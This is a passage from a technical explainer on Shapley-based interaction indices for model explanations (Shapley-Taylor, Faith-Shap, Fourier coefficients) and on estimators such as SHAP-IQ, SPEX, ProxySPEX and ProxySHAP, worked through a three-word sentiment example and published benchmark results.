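The Shapley-Taylor index also takes its weights from a random ordering of the words, but it doesn't glue the pair together. The context is the set of words that come before both members of the pair. The interaction between "not" and "bad" is 8 without "really" and 11 with it. "Really" comes before both words in a third of the orders, so at order two the pair scores (2 × 8 + 11)/3 = 9. Each pair's score includes a third of the three-word interaction, and the single words keep −1, 0 and −4. The total is −5 + 9 + 1 − 1 = 4. The index is named partly after the Taylor series, which also uses exact terms at a starting point and gathers the rest into a remainder.

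The *n*-Shapley values of Bordt and von Luxburg reach the same total differently. They keep the Shapley interaction index for sets of the maximum order *n* and correct the scores of all smaller sets:

$$\Phi^n_S=\begin{cases}I^{\text{Sh}}(S) & |S|=n\\[4pt] \Phi^{n-1}_S+B_{n-|S|}\displaystyle\sum_{K\subseteq N\setminus S,\ |K|=n-|S|}I^{\text{Sh}}(S\cup K) & |S|<n\end{cases}$$

The *B*'s are the Bernoulli numbers, with *B*₁ = −1/2 and *B*₂ = 1/6. At order two, the rule subtracts half of each pair's score from the Shapley values of its two members. The value for "not" becomes 4 − (9.5 + 1.5)/2 = −1.5, the value for "really" becomes −0.5, and the value for "bad" becomes −4.5. These three values and the pair scores add up to 4.

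| Index, up to order two | not | really | bad | not+really | not+bad | really+bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Möbius coefficients | −1 | 0 | −4 | 0 | 8 | −2 | 1 |
| Shapley interaction | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 9.5 | −0.5 | 14.5 |
| Banzhaf interaction | 3.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 1.5 | 9.5 | −0.5 | 13.75 |
| Shapley-Taylor | −1 | 0 | −4 | 1 | 9 | −1 | 4 |
| *n*-Shapley (*n* = 2) | −1.5 | −0.5 | −4.5 | 1.5 | 9.5 | −0.5 | 4 |
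| Faith-Shap | −1.5 | −0.5 | −4.5 | 1.5 | 9.5 | −0.5 | 4 |

The Möbius coefficients also add up to 4 once the triple is included. At order three, Shapley-Taylor, *n*-Shapley and Faith-Shap all equal the Möbius coefficients, because no higher-order interactions are left to distribute.

The scores of −0.5 for "really" are a weakness, since the word scores 0 by itself. The three pairs together receive 4.5 from the triple's effect of 3, so each single word receives −0.5 to offset the excess. Dhamdhere and colleagues criticise this kind of correction using a model that adds 1 for each of three features and a further *c* if all three are present. Subtracting half of each pair's score from each of its features leaves every feature with 1 − *c*/6, which is negative for large *c* even though no feature lowers the output. (Their paper gives 1 − *c*/3, but its own formula yields 1 − *c*/6.) Shapley-Taylor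 gives each feature 1 and each pair *c*/3.

### Faithfulness and Faith-Shap

The last row of the table comes from treating an explanation as a prediction. If an explanation assigns a score *E*(*T*) to every set up to some order, one can predict the model's score for any mask by adding up the scores of all the sets it contains. The faithfulness of the explanation, or R², measures how good these predictions are. In the definition that Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, use,

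$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_{S}\big(\hat v(S)-v(S)\big)^2}{\sum_{S}\big(v(S)-\bar v\big)^2}$$

where $\hat v$ is the prediction, $\bar v$ is the model's mean score, and both sums run over all masks. An R² of 1 means the explanation reproduces every score. An R² of 0 means it does no better than predicting the mean every time, and a worse explanation gets a negative value.

For "not really bad", the mean is −0.625 and the denominator of R² is 75.875. The Shapley values predict 4 for every mask that contains "not" and 0 for every other mask. Their squared errors sum to 103, so R² is 1 − 103/75.875 = −0.36. Butler and colleagues cite earlier results in which SHAP also had a negative R² for real models on long inputs.

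Shapley values are nevertheless a best fit of a certain kind. Among all additive explanations that are exactly right for the empty mask and the full one, they have the smallest squared error, provided the other masks get suitable weights. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, extended this property to interactions. Faith-Shap consists of the scores, up to order *k*, that minimise

$$\sum_{S}\mu(S)\Big(v(S)-\sum_{T\subseteq S,\ |T|\le k}E(T)\Big)^2,\qquad \mu(S)\propto\frac{p-1}{\binom{p}{|S|}\,|S|\,(p-|S|)}$$

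and that match the empty and the full mask exactly. With three units, the six masks in between all have the same weight. The best fit at order two is then off by 0.5 on each of them, for an R² of 1 − 1.5/75.875 = 0.980. Shapley-Taylor is exact for single words but off by 1 on each pair.

| Explanation of "not really bad" | R² |
|---|---|
| Shapley values | −0.36 |
| Best additive fit, free to miss both ends | 0.37 |
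| Möbius coefficients, triple left out | 0.88 |
| Shapley-Taylor, order two | 0.960 |
| Faith-Shap, order two | 0.980 |
| Faith-Banzhaf, order two | 0.985 |

Faith-Banzhaf, which Tsai and colleagues define alongside Faith-Shap, is the best fit when all masks have equal weight and the explanation doesn't have to match the model on the empty or full input. No other explanation of the same order can therefore have a higher R². On this phrase, it predicts 3.625 for the full input instead of 4.

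The two kinds of weights differ more as the number of units grows. With 196 image patches, Faith-Shap gives the masks with one visible patch about 49 times as much total weight as the masks with 98 visible patches. R² is an average over all masks, nearly all of which keep about half of the patches visible. An explanation can therefore be optimal by the Faith-Shap criterion and still have a mediocre R².

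On three words, Faith-Shap and the *n*-Shapley values coincide, but they part ways from four units on. Suppose a model adds 1 when four particular words are all present and nothing otherwise. At order two, the indices share out that 1 as follows:

| Index | Each of 4 words | Each of 6 pairs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 1/4 | 1/3 | 3 |
| Banzhaf interaction | 1/8 | 1/4 | 2 |
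| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 1/6 | 1 |
| *n*-Shapley | −1/4 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/5 | 3/10 | 1 |

### Fourier coefficients

The Möbius representation builds the value function from terms that switch on when every unit of a set is present. (AND-OR interactions add terms that need only one of the units.) The Fourier representation uses parity instead. The function belonging to a set *T* equals +1 if the mask keeps an even number of the units in *T* and −1 if it keeps an odd number. In the convention of *SPEX* and *ProxySPEX*,

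$$F(T)=\frac{1}{2^p}\sum_{S\subseteq N}(-1)^{|S\cap T|}\,v(S),\qquad v(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq N}(-1)^{|S\cap T|}F(T)$$

The coefficient for "not+bad" is the sum of the scores for masks that keep both words or neither (3, 4, 0 and 0), minus the sum for masks that keep exactly one (−1, −1, −4 and −6), divided by 8. This gives (7 + 12)/8 = 2.375. The other coefficients are −0.625 for the empty set (the mean score), −1.875 for "not", 0.125 each for "really" and "bad", 0.375 for "not+really", −0.125 for "really+bad" and −0.375 for all three words together.

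The Fourier coefficients are harder to interpret than Möbius coefficients, and "bad" again looks unimportant by itself. But parity functions are uncorrelated over the masks, so the variance of the model's scores is the sum of the squared coefficients, excluding the mean. The variance here is 9.48, of which "not+bad" accounts for 59% and "not" for 37%. Keeping those two coefficients and the mean gives an R² of 0.97, which is higher than Shapley-Taylor gives with six scores. To get a high R² from as few terms as possible, one can keep the largest Fourier coefficients. Methods for long inputs rely on this to limit the number of model calls.

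Butler and colleagues list conversions to the other indices. Two of them cover most needs:

$$I^{\text{Bz}}(T)=(-2)^{|T|}F(T),\qquad m(T)=(-2)^{|T|}\sum_{S\supseteq T}F(S)$$

For "not+bad" these give 4 × 2.375 = 9.5 and 4 × (2.375 − 0.375) = 8, as before. The table in *ProxySPEX* lists the Banzhaf conversion as −2*F*(*T*), which holds only for single units. The Shapley value of a unit is −2 times the sum of *F*(*S*)/|*S*| over the sets *S* of odd size that contain it. For "not" that is −2 × (−1.875 − 0.375/3) = 4. Some authors assign +1 to kept units and −1 to removed ones, which reverses the sign of every coefficient of odd order.

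### The axioms that separate the indices

All of these indices extend three of the four properties that uniquely determine the Shapley value: linearity (scores for a sum of value functions add up), symmetry (identical effects get identical scores) and the dummy axiom (any set containing a unit that never changes the output scores zero). The fourth property, efficiency, requires the scores to sum to the full output minus the empty one. For interactions, even all four properties do not determine a unique index. The Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap rows above both add up to 4, and both indices satisfy the other three axioms. Each proposal therefore adds a different requirement to single out its own index.

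Roubens and Grabisch add a recursive axiom, which requires the interaction of a set to equal the score of the set without one member *j* when *j* is always present, minus the same score when *j* is always absent. The Shapley value of "not" is 8.5 (the average of 7 and 10) when "bad" is always present and −1 when "bad" is always absent, so their interaction is 9.5. The axiom is an appealing way to explain an interaction to someone who already understands Shapley values, but it is incompatible with efficiency.

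Dhamdhere and colleagues instead require that a pure interaction among several units not contribute to the scores of smaller sets, except those of the maximum order. This requirement, which they call interaction distribution, is why the single words keep −1, 0 and −4 in the Shapley-Taylor row.

Banzhaf indices satisfy 2-efficiency, which means that when two features are merged, the index of the merged unit is the sum of the separate indices. If "not really" is treated as one unit, its interaction with "bad" is 4 + 1 + 4 + 0 = 9, which equals the sum of the separate interactions, 9.5 − 0.5. The merged unit's own Banzhaf value is 3.5, the sum of 3.75 and −0.25. Its Shapley value is also 3.5, but the separate Shapley values add up to 4. This is a reason to prefer Banzhaf scores when merging image patches to reduce model calls, because the coarse explanation is then consistent with the fine one.

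| Index | Efficiency | Recursive | Interaction distribution | Merging | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Banzhaf interaction | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| Shapley-Taylor | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| Faith-Shap | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Faith-Banzhaf | no | no | no | yes | yes |

Tsai and colleagues regard the recursive and distribution axioms as less natural than the original four, and present Faith-Shap as the proper generalisation of the Shapley value. Among best fits, it is the only index that satisfies all four original axioms. But requiring a best fit also adds a condition, and whether that condition is more natural depends on whether one wants to predict masked outputs.

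### Reading the sign

Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues (2024), in *shapiq*, give the usual interpretation of the sign, in which a positive derivative indicates synergy, a negative one indicates redundancy, and zero means that the effects simply add up. This interpretation works when the units raise the score, but synergy and redundancy are reversed when they lower it. For example, "really" and "bad" have a Möbius coefficient of −2 because "really" strengthens the negative effect of "bad", so the negative sign here indicates synergy.

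Tsai and colleagues used Faith-Shap at order two to explain a BERT classifier's predictions on film reviews. In a review complaining of getting "a headache instead", the words "headache" and "instead" each lowered the probability of a positive label, but their interaction was +0.396 because the second word partly repeats what the first conveys. Some of this interaction may only reflect the fact that a probability can't fall below zero. "Never" and "forgot" also had negative individual scores and a positive interaction, of 0.818, but in their case it arises because the two words together reverse the meaning. Telling redundancy from reversal requires comparing the interaction with the individual scores. Redundancy only makes the joint effect smaller in magnitude than the sum of those scores, whereas reversal changes its sign.

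The sign of an interaction can also depend on which other words are present. "Really" and "bad" interact by −2 without "not" and by +1 with it, and the indices weight these two values differently. Opposite signs can even average to zero. Dhamdhere and colleagues give the example of a majority vote among three features, which outputs 1 if at least two are present. Each pair interacts by +1 when the third feature is absent and by −1 when it is present, so the Shapley interaction index of every pair is 0 even though the features interact. Shapley-Taylor gives more weight to the case where the third feature is absent, so each pair gets 1/3.

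### Why no index is right for every question

Shapley-Taylor gives sensible scores for the majority vote, but Tsai and colleagues built an example on which it fails. Eleven people work on a task that needs at least two of them. Each contributes 1, and friction between each pair lowers the output by 0.1, so all eleven together produce 11 − 5.5 = 5.5. A lone worker produces nothing, so Shapley-Taylor gives each individual 0 and has to spread the 5.5 over the 55 pairs, at +0.1 each. These positive scores indicate that pairs help, even though friction between them lowers the output. Faith-Shap gives each worker 0.95 and each pair −0.091, close to the 1 and −0.1 in the setup.

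But Faith-Shap's 0.95 poorly describes what one person achieves alone, which is nothing. The disagreement is about what an individual score should mean, and more data about the value function would not settle it.

The right interaction score for "not" and "bad" also depends on the question. The Möbius coefficient, 8, measures what the two words do together without "really". With "really" in place, as in the phrase the model received, their interaction is 11, the quantity PredDiff estimates for image regions. Averaging over contexts gives 9.5. If the scores must add up to the model's output, one index gives 9 and leaves the single words' scores unchanged, while another gives 9.5 and changes those scores but better predicts the output for masked phrases. None of these indices measures which word acts on the other, a question that directed interactions address.

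These answers differ only because the triple's coefficient is not zero. If it were, every index would give the pair 8. Bordt and von Luxburg prove more generally that when a model has no interactions above order *n*, the *n*-Shapley values, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap of order *n* all recover the same components, as long as the value function does not itself introduce interactions through correlated features. They also computed the full decomposition for several standard classifiers on small tables and found that a random forest that predicts income relied heavily on interactions of very high order. The choice of index would matter a good deal for such a model.

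## Estimating interactions from a limited number of model calls

Computing the indices for "not really bad" took eight model calls, one for each mask. Each additional unit doubles the number of masks, so 100 units have about 10³⁰. Anyone explaining a paragraph or a photograph therefore has to limit the number of model calls and estimate the index from the masks the model has scored.

A single pair's Shapley interaction index is easy to estimate by averaging the discrete derivative over randomly drawn contexts. Each context takes four model calls, so 100 contexts take 400. But 100 units form 4,950 pairs, and estimating each pair separately would take almost two million calls. Practical estimators therefore use each call for many sets at once.

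### Sampling masks

Permutation sampling is an early way to share calls. It adds the units one at a time in a random order, and each pair of neighbours in the order yields one derivative. With 14 units, one ordering takes up to 28 calls and updates the estimates for only 13 of the 91 pairs.

Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues (2023), in *SHAP-IQ*, removed this waste by writing out the derivatives in an index and collecting the terms by mask, so that every score appears once:

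$$I(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq N}(-1)^{|S|-|S\cap T|}\;w\big(|T|-|S\cap T|\big)\;\big[v(T)-v(\emptyset)\big]$$

Here *T* runs over all masks, and *w* is the index's weight for a context of that size. In "not really bad", *w* is 1/2 for every pair under the Shapley interaction index. One model call on the mask "really bad", which scores −6, updates the indices of all three pairs. It adds −3 to the index of "really+bad" because the mask keeps both words, and +3 to the index of each other pair because the mask keeps only one of that pair's words.

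SHAP-IQ draws masks at random, divides each term by the probability of drawing that mask, and averages the results. The estimate is unbiased, and its typical error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples. The same samples give an estimate of the error.

SHAP-IQ's estimates can be noisy because it averages whole scores instead of differences between the scores of similar masks. If most masks score around 5, it has to estimate an interaction of 0.1 by adding and subtracting numbers near 5, which cancel only on average. Thies and colleagues point out that the variance grows with the square of the scores.

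One way to reduce sampling noise is to run small groups of masks completely and sample only from the rest, as SHAP-IQ does. With 14 units, for example, only 30 masks keep at most one unit or remove at most one. In one comparison, Fumagalli and colleagues got better estimates by dropping the sampled part, which means that sampling noise added more error than ignoring those masks did.

SHAP-IQ was tested against exact values on 50 film reviews with 14 units each and 50 photographs divided into 14 superpixels each. It was more accurate than permutation sampling for the Shapley and Shapley-Taylor indices. For Faith-Shap, a regression was more accurate on the reviews, but SHAP-IQ was more accurate on an artificial function of 30 units.

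SVARM-IQ, the estimator that Kolpaczki and colleagues checked on merged image patches, reduces the noise by grouping masks before averaging their scores. For each pair of units, it groups the masks by which of the two they keep and how many other units they keep. With 14 units, each mask belongs to exactly one of 4 × 13 = 52 groups per pair. SVARM-IQ averages the scores within each group and combines these averages using the signs and weights of the index.

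Scores tend to depend heavily on how much of the input is visible, so they vary less within a group than overall. Because each group's weight is fixed, drawing too many nearly complete inputs by chance no longer distorts the result. Each call still updates the estimates for all 91 pairs.

### Fitting a regression

The other approach is regression. Shapley values are the best additive fit to the scores under suitable weights, and KernelSHAP, the standard estimator for them, computes this fit from a sample of masks. Faith-Shap is also defined as a best fit, so the same method can estimate it if the regression has one term for every set of features up to the maximum order.

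The Shapley interaction index has no such definition, and for a long time nobody knew a regression that would produce it. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *KernelSHAP-IQ*, found one that works in stages. The first stage fits the Shapley values. The second fits the pair scores to whatever the Shapley values failed to predict, using

$$\hat v_2(T)=\hat v_1(T)-\frac12\sum_{|\{i,j\}\cap T|=1}I^{\text{Sh}}(\{i,j\})$$

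where $\hat v_1$ is the prediction from the Shapley values and the sum covers the pairs with exactly one member in the mask. For the mask that keeps only "not", the Shapley values predict 4. Two pairs have one member there, "not+really" with 1.5 and "not+bad" with 9.5. Subtracting half of their total gives −1.5, close to the true score of −1.

For pairs, Fumagalli and colleagues proved that this regression returns the exact index once it includes every mask. For larger sets, they conjectured the same result and checked it numerically. KernelSHAP-IQ beat SHAP-IQ, SVARM-IQ and permutation sampling on two tables, one with 8 columns and one with 12. On 14-word reviews, it matched SVARM-IQ for pairs and beat it for triples. Errors in an early stage carry over into later ones, so estimates for high orders are less accurate when few model calls are available.

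A simpler variant fits all orders in a single regression. It often does better with few calls, but it doesn't converge to the right interaction values as the number of calls grows.

### Why listing every set stops at about 20 units

All of these estimators keep a separate score for every set up to the chosen order.

| Units | Pairs | Triples | Sets of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 190 | 1,140 | 4,845 |
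| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 | 3,921,225 |

An ordinary regression needs at least as many masks as unknowns, so fitting every set of up to three units among 100 would take more than 166,000 model calls. The computation also grows with the square of the number of unknowns. When Kang and colleagues ran such regressions on film reviews, they could include sets of four words for reviews of up to 15 words, triples for up to 31 and pairs for up to 63. For longer reviews, they could use only first-order methods.

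The usual figure of about 20 units is therefore not a strict limit. It partly reflects how researchers test their estimators, because checking estimates against exact values requires running the model on every mask, which takes about a million calls for 20 units. Tests on 30 or 40 units used artificial functions whose interactions can be calculated from a formula.

Most of these estimators are available in shapiq, an open-source Python library by Muschalik and colleagues. The user supplies a model, a maximum order and a limit on model calls, such as 1,024, and receives a score for each set. For small inputs, the library computes 18 indices and related quantities exactly. It also includes more than 2,000 precomputed test cases, so researchers can test a new estimator without rerunning the underlying models.

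### SPEX: finding interactions without listing them

SPEX, by Kang and colleagues, finds the large Fourier coefficients without going through the list of sets. It assumes that only a few coefficients are large and chooses its masks so that it can identify them. Whether the assumption holds for real networks is a separate question. The phrase "not really bad" is just long enough to illustrate the method's three steps.

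The first step adds the Fourier coefficients together in bins. For example, two model calls give the sums of two bins that together hold all eight coefficients. The model scores 0 on a mask that keeps nothing and −4 on a mask that keeps only "bad". Half the difference between the first score and the second is 2, which is the sum of the coefficients for the four sets that contain "bad" (0.125, 2.375, −0.125 and −0.375). Half the sum of the two scores is −2, which is the total for the four sets without "bad".

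The first bin contains one large coefficient, 2.375, but we can't tell from the bin's total of 2 which set that coefficient belongs to. The second step identifies the set by shifting the masks. Shifting by a unit means flipping it in both masks, removing it where it was present and adding it where it was absent. Each coefficient whose set contains that unit then changes sign, and the others stay the same. If one coefficient dominates the bin, the total changes sign exactly when the flipped unit is in that coefficient's set.

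| Unit flipped | Masks | Scores | Bin with "bad" | Bin without "bad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | nothing / bad | 0 / −4 | 2 | −2 |
| not | not / not, bad | −1 / 3 | −2 | 1 |
| really | really / really, bad | 0 / −6 | 3 | −3 |
| bad | bad / nothing | −4 / 0 | −2 | −2 |

In the bin with "bad", the sign changes for "not" and for "bad" but not for "really", so the large coefficient belongs to "not+bad". Undoing the sign changes and averaging the four values gives 2.25, close to the true 2.375.

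The sizes of a bin's values show whether it is clean. A single coefficient keeps its size under every shift, and the values in this bin stay between 2 and 3 in size. The other bin contains two sizeable coefficients, the mean of −0.625 and the −1.875 for "not". A shift by "not" flips the sign of the "not" coefficient but leaves the mean unchanged, so the sizes range from 1 to 3.

For longer inputs, SPEX draws *b* random masks and combines each of their 2^*b* subsets into a new mask, which keeps a unit if it occurs in an odd number of the masks in that subset. With *b* = 8, this gives 256 masks and 256 bins. Two sets of units share a bin if, for each of the eight random masks, the numbers of units they have in that mask are both even or both odd.

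If 100 coefficients are large and fall into the bins at random, each has about a 68% chance of being the only large one in its bin. SPEX therefore repeats the procedure with three independent groupings, which raises the chance that a large coefficient is alone in at least one of them to about 97%. When SPEX identifies a coefficient, it subtracts that coefficient from its bins in all three groupings. If one of those bins held two large coefficients, SPEX can then decode the other.

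With one shift per unit, 100 units require 100 shifts plus the unshifted masks, or 3 × 256 × 101 = 77,568 calls. The third step reduces this number by flipping many units at once. Each unit gets a number from 1 to 100, written with seven binary digits. The first shift flips all units whose first digit is 1, the second shift flips all units whose second digit is 1, and so on. If the large coefficient belongs to a single unit, the seven signs give the binary digits of that unit's number.

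Identifying pairs takes more shifts, because units 37 and 12 together produce the same seven signs as unit 41 alone. The extra shifts come from BCH codes, which engineers developed for correcting errors in digital messages. The codes specify the flips so that every set of up to *t* units produces its own pattern of signs, and they need only about *t* log₂ *p* shifts for *p* units. Kang and colleagues use *t* = 5. Sets of fewer than five units leave some capacity for correcting errors, so SPEX can still identify a pair if noise from the small coefficients has reversed three of the signs.

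For 100 units, the total is about

$$3\times 256\times 5\times\log_2 100\approx 25{,}500$$

calls. The actual number is 31,488, because the codes come only in certain lengths, and the one for 93 to 215 units has 40 shifts. For comparison, there are 75 million sets of exactly five units. The number of calls grows slowly from there, to 43,008 for inputs of about 1,000 to 2,000 units.

An earlier algorithm from the same group searched for Möbius coefficients in a similar way but failed in practice. A Möbius coefficient of order five adds and subtracts 32 scores, so small errors accumulate, whereas a Fourier coefficient averages over all masks.

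### How well SPEX reproduces the model

Kang and colleagues measured R² on 10,000 new random masks per input. They explained a small sentiment classifier on film reviews. They also explained a three-billion-parameter language model on questions about several Wikipedia articles (HotpotQA) and questions that require counting or adding (DROP). The first-order column gives the result for LIME or Banzhaf values, whichever did better.

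| Input | SPEX | First-order | Faith-Banzhaf, highest order that ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 (order 4) |
| Reviews, 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.90 (order 2) |
| Reviews, 128–255 words | 0.82 | 0.63 | |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.84 (order 4) |
| HotpotQA, 16–31 sentences | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.72 (order 3) |
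| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.53 (order 2) |
| DROP, 256–511 words | 0.48 | 0.44 | |
| DROP, 512–1,023 words | 0.55 | 0.48 | |

The first row provides little evidence about SPEX, because for inputs of up to 14 words its nominal number of calls exceeds the number of possible masks. On HotpotQA passages of 16 to 31 sentences, the exhaustive regression did better than SPEX. The evidence for SPEX comes from the longer inputs, where no other interaction method in the comparison could run. SPEX beats the first-order methods on all of them, but on DROP passages of 256 to 511 words the gain is only 0.04, and about half of the variation remains unexplained.

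A high-order interaction can still be informative when scores for single features mislead. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people. The model answered as if this were the usual dilemma and was right only 8% of the time. Shapley values attributed the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found an order-four interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley".

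Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026) report in *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* that replacing "trolley" with "tram" or "streetcar" hardly changed the answers, while replacing all four words with synonyms brought the failure rate close to zero. Replacing four words changes more of the text than replacing two, so a stricter test would also replace four words that SPEX did not select.

### Nested interactions and ProxySPEX

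Even 30,000 calls are too many for a large language model. ProxySPEX, by Butler and colleagues, uses about a tenth as many by also exploiting the tendency of large interactions to be nested. If a set of three units has a large Fourier coefficient, some of the pairs and single units within it usually do too.

Butler and colleagues measure this with the direct subset rate. For each of the *k* sets with the largest coefficients, they find the share of members whose individual removal leaves another of the *k* sets. The rate is the average of these shares. In "not really bad", the three largest coefficients belong to "not+bad", "not" and the empty set. Removing "bad" from "not+bad" leaves "not", which is one of the three, but removing "not" leaves "bad", which isn't, so the pair gets 1/2. The other two sets get 1, so the rate is 83%.

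The rate stayed above 80% for both the 20 film reviews and the 20 image-caption pairs at every value of *k* tested. It is high partly because the empty set always counts as 1, as does every single unit once the empty set is on the list. Under a second measure, a set passes if it can be built up one unit at a time without leaving the list, and nearly every set passed. The strictest measure requires all of a set's subsets to be on the list. It falls as *k* grows, so the nesting is strong but incomplete.

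Decision trees are good at finding nested interactions. A tree divides the masks by whether they keep one particular unit, then divides each branch by another unit, and predicts the average score in each final group, or leaf. At each step, it chooses the unit that most reduces the error. For "not really bad", the first choice is "not", because its Fourier coefficient of −1.875 is far larger than the 0.125 of the other two words. If both branches then split on "bad", there are four leaves:

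| Leaf | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| "not" and "bad" kept | 3, 4 | 3.5 |
| only "not" kept | −1, −1 | −1 |
| only "bad" kept | −4, −6 | −5 |
| both removed | 0, 0 | 0 |

"Bad" looks irrelevant at first, but after the tree splits the masks by whether they contain "not", "bad" makes a large difference in both branches. The leaves give the exact Fourier coefficient of "not+bad", (3.5 + 0 + 1 + 5)/4 = 2.375.

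ProxySPEX queries the model on uniformly random masks and uses gradient boosting to fit hundreds or thousands of trees, each to the errors left by the previous ones. It extracts the Fourier coefficients of all the trees, adds them up and keeps the largest. About 200 are enough to match the accuracy of the full list. A final regression re-estimates the kept coefficients if cross-validation shows an improvement.

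The tests used at most 8*p* log₂ *p* model calls for an input with *p* units, or about 5,300 calls for 100 units. The baseline was LASSO, a first-order regression that sets small coefficients to zero. Butler and colleagues used reviews and DROP passages of 256 to 512 words, HotpotQA passages of 64 to 128 sentences, and image-caption pairs with 60 to 85 patches and words.

ProxySPEX's R² was about 15% to 25% higher than LASSO's on average, and the gap grew with the budget because LASSO stopped improving. Removing the units ProxySPEX picked also changed the model's output over 20% more than removing those LASSO picked. With so few calls, SPEX mostly failed to beat LASSO.

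ProxySPEX reduces running time by less than it reduces model calls, because fitting the trees also takes time. At equal accuracy, it was about three times as fast as SPEX on the small sentiment classifier and five times as fast on CLIP. The speedup should get closer to tenfold as the model gets slower.

Trees lose their advantage when interactions are not nested. If a pair has a large coefficient but neither member does, no first split reduces the error, so there is no basis for splitting on either unit. Butler and colleagues confirmed this with an artificial function made of only ten random interactions of order five, on which the boosted trees did poorly. SPEX doesn't depend on nesting, so it is the safer choice for such a function if enough model calls are available.

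### ProxySHAP and the correction for what the trees miss

Thies and colleagues identified two remaining problems with ProxySPEX, which their method, ProxySHAP, addresses. First, extracting Fourier coefficients from a single tree takes time that can grow as 4^*d* with the tree's depth *d*, or about a million steps at depth ten. Second, the result describes the trees, which may differ from the model.

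This method computes the desired index directly from the leaves, without the Fourier coefficients. A mask reaches a given leaf exactly when it keeps certain units and removes certain others. Each leaf is therefore a simple value function, whose interactions follow from a formula that needs only the sizes of these two groups and their overlap with the set in question. Adding up the leaves gives the exact index of the whole tree. For "not+bad", the sum is 3.5 + 1 + 5 + 0 = 9.5, the correct Shapley interaction. The time per interaction grows linearly with the size of the trees, and a set whose units never occur together on one path through a tree scores zero without any calculation.

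The tree from the example never splits on "really", so it gives "not+really" and "really+bad" an interaction of 0. The true values are 1.5 and −0.5. ProxySHAP can recover them because these indices are linear, which means that

$$I(v)=I(\hat v)+I(v-\hat v)$$

where $\hat v$ is the function that the trees compute. The first term is exact. For the second, ProxySHAP takes the errors of the trees on the masks it has already run and applies SHAP-IQ's estimator to them, at no cost in further calls. In the example, the errors are at most 1 in size, while the original scores go up to 6. Since the variance grows with the square of the values, the correction is much less noisy than running SHAP-IQ on the scores themselves. With all eight masks, it gives exactly 1.5 and −0.5.

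With few masks and many units, the correction can do more harm than good. Suppose one draws *m* masks in such a way that every mask size is equally likely. Thies and colleagues prove that, for Shapley interactions of order *k*, the variance of the estimator is at most of the order of

$$\frac{V^2\,p^{\,k-1}}{m}\qquad (k\ge 2)$$

where *V* is the largest absolute value that goes into the average, in this case the largest error of the trees. For single units, log *p* takes the place of the power of *p*.

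The growth comes from masks that are rarely drawn but heavily weighted. With 100 units, the mask that keeps only the two members of a pair has a weight of 1/99 in the pair's index, but it comes up only about twice in a million draws. To keep the estimate unbiased, its value must be multiplied by 5,050 in the average whenever it comes up.

With 10,000 calls, the factor *p*^(*k*−1)/*m* is 0.003 for pairs among 30 units and 0.01 for pairs among 100. For triples among 100 units it reaches 1, and the noise can then be as large as the errors the correction is meant to remove. The theorem doesn't strictly cover ProxySHAP, because ProxySHAP uses the same masks to fit the trees and to correct them, but the experiments follow the same pattern. On 32 tabular datasets, the correction reliably improved estimates of Shapley values. It improved estimates for pairs when there were few units or many calls,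 and it often made estimates of higher-order interactions worse.

Thies and colleagues advise using the correction mainly below 30 units. Above that, it is worthwhile only if the budget is much larger than *p*^(*k*−1), which in their experiments meant more than 10,000 calls for medium-sized inputs.

Across 54 datasets of tables, images, text, graphs and image-caption pairs, ProxySHAP had lower errors than both ProxySPEX, previously the best method with few model calls, and KernelSHAP-IQ, previously the best with many. Its squared error was often several orders of magnitude lower. Many of the tabular models were boosted trees, which favours an estimator built from trees, but ProxySHAP was also more accurate for transformers and other networks.

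CLIP had 60 to 72 units and no exact values to compare with, so Thies and colleagues judged the explanations by how the model's score changed when they removed or restored the top-ranked units. In the same computing time, ProxySHAP without the correction gave better explanations than ProxySPEX or the regression from earlier work. Adding the correction took about ten times as long and did not improve the explanations, which is consistent with the rule of 30 units.

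These results don't show that ProxySPEX is worse for every purpose. Where exact values were available, Thies and colleagues scored the methods by their error in a particular index. Butler and colleagues instead optimised R² over random masks. As with Faith-Shap, a method that does well on one measure may not do well on the other.

### Choosing an estimator

| Units | Calls one can afford | Estimator |
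|---|---|---|
| up to about 16 | all masks, at most 65,536 | exact computation |
| up to about 30 | hundreds to thousands | ProxySHAP with the correction |
| 30 to 1,000 or more | thousands | ProxySHAP without the correction for a given index, ProxySPEX for a short list of Fourier terms |
| 100 to 1,000 or more | 30,000 to 43,000 | SPEX, if the interactions may not be nested |

The boundaries are approximate. The quality of ProxySHAP depends on how well its trees fit, and tuning the trees' settings reduced its error substantially. Thies and colleagues derived a fixed set of settings from the tuned runs, which did about as well as full tuning for small and medium budgets.

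When there are few units and many model calls are available, KernelSHAP-IQ and SVARM-IQ offer an independent check, because neither relies on trees. For inputs of a few dozen units, Kang and colleagues also suggest a direct LASSO regression on all Fourier terms up to a low order. In their tests, this usually had a higher R² than the regressions for Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf.

Exact values aren't available for long inputs, but researchers can always set aside some masks and test how well the explanation predicts the model's scores on them. Butler and colleagues set aside 1,000 masks per input, a modest addition to a budget of several thousand model calls. If the trees predict these scores badly, there is little reason to trust the interactions read from them.

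Averaging over random contexts is enough to test one particular pair, such as whether a symptom and a drug interact in a model's output for a medical report, without any of these methods. It takes the same few hundred calls whether the report has 20 units or 2,000.

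## Interactions from second derivatives and from other attributions

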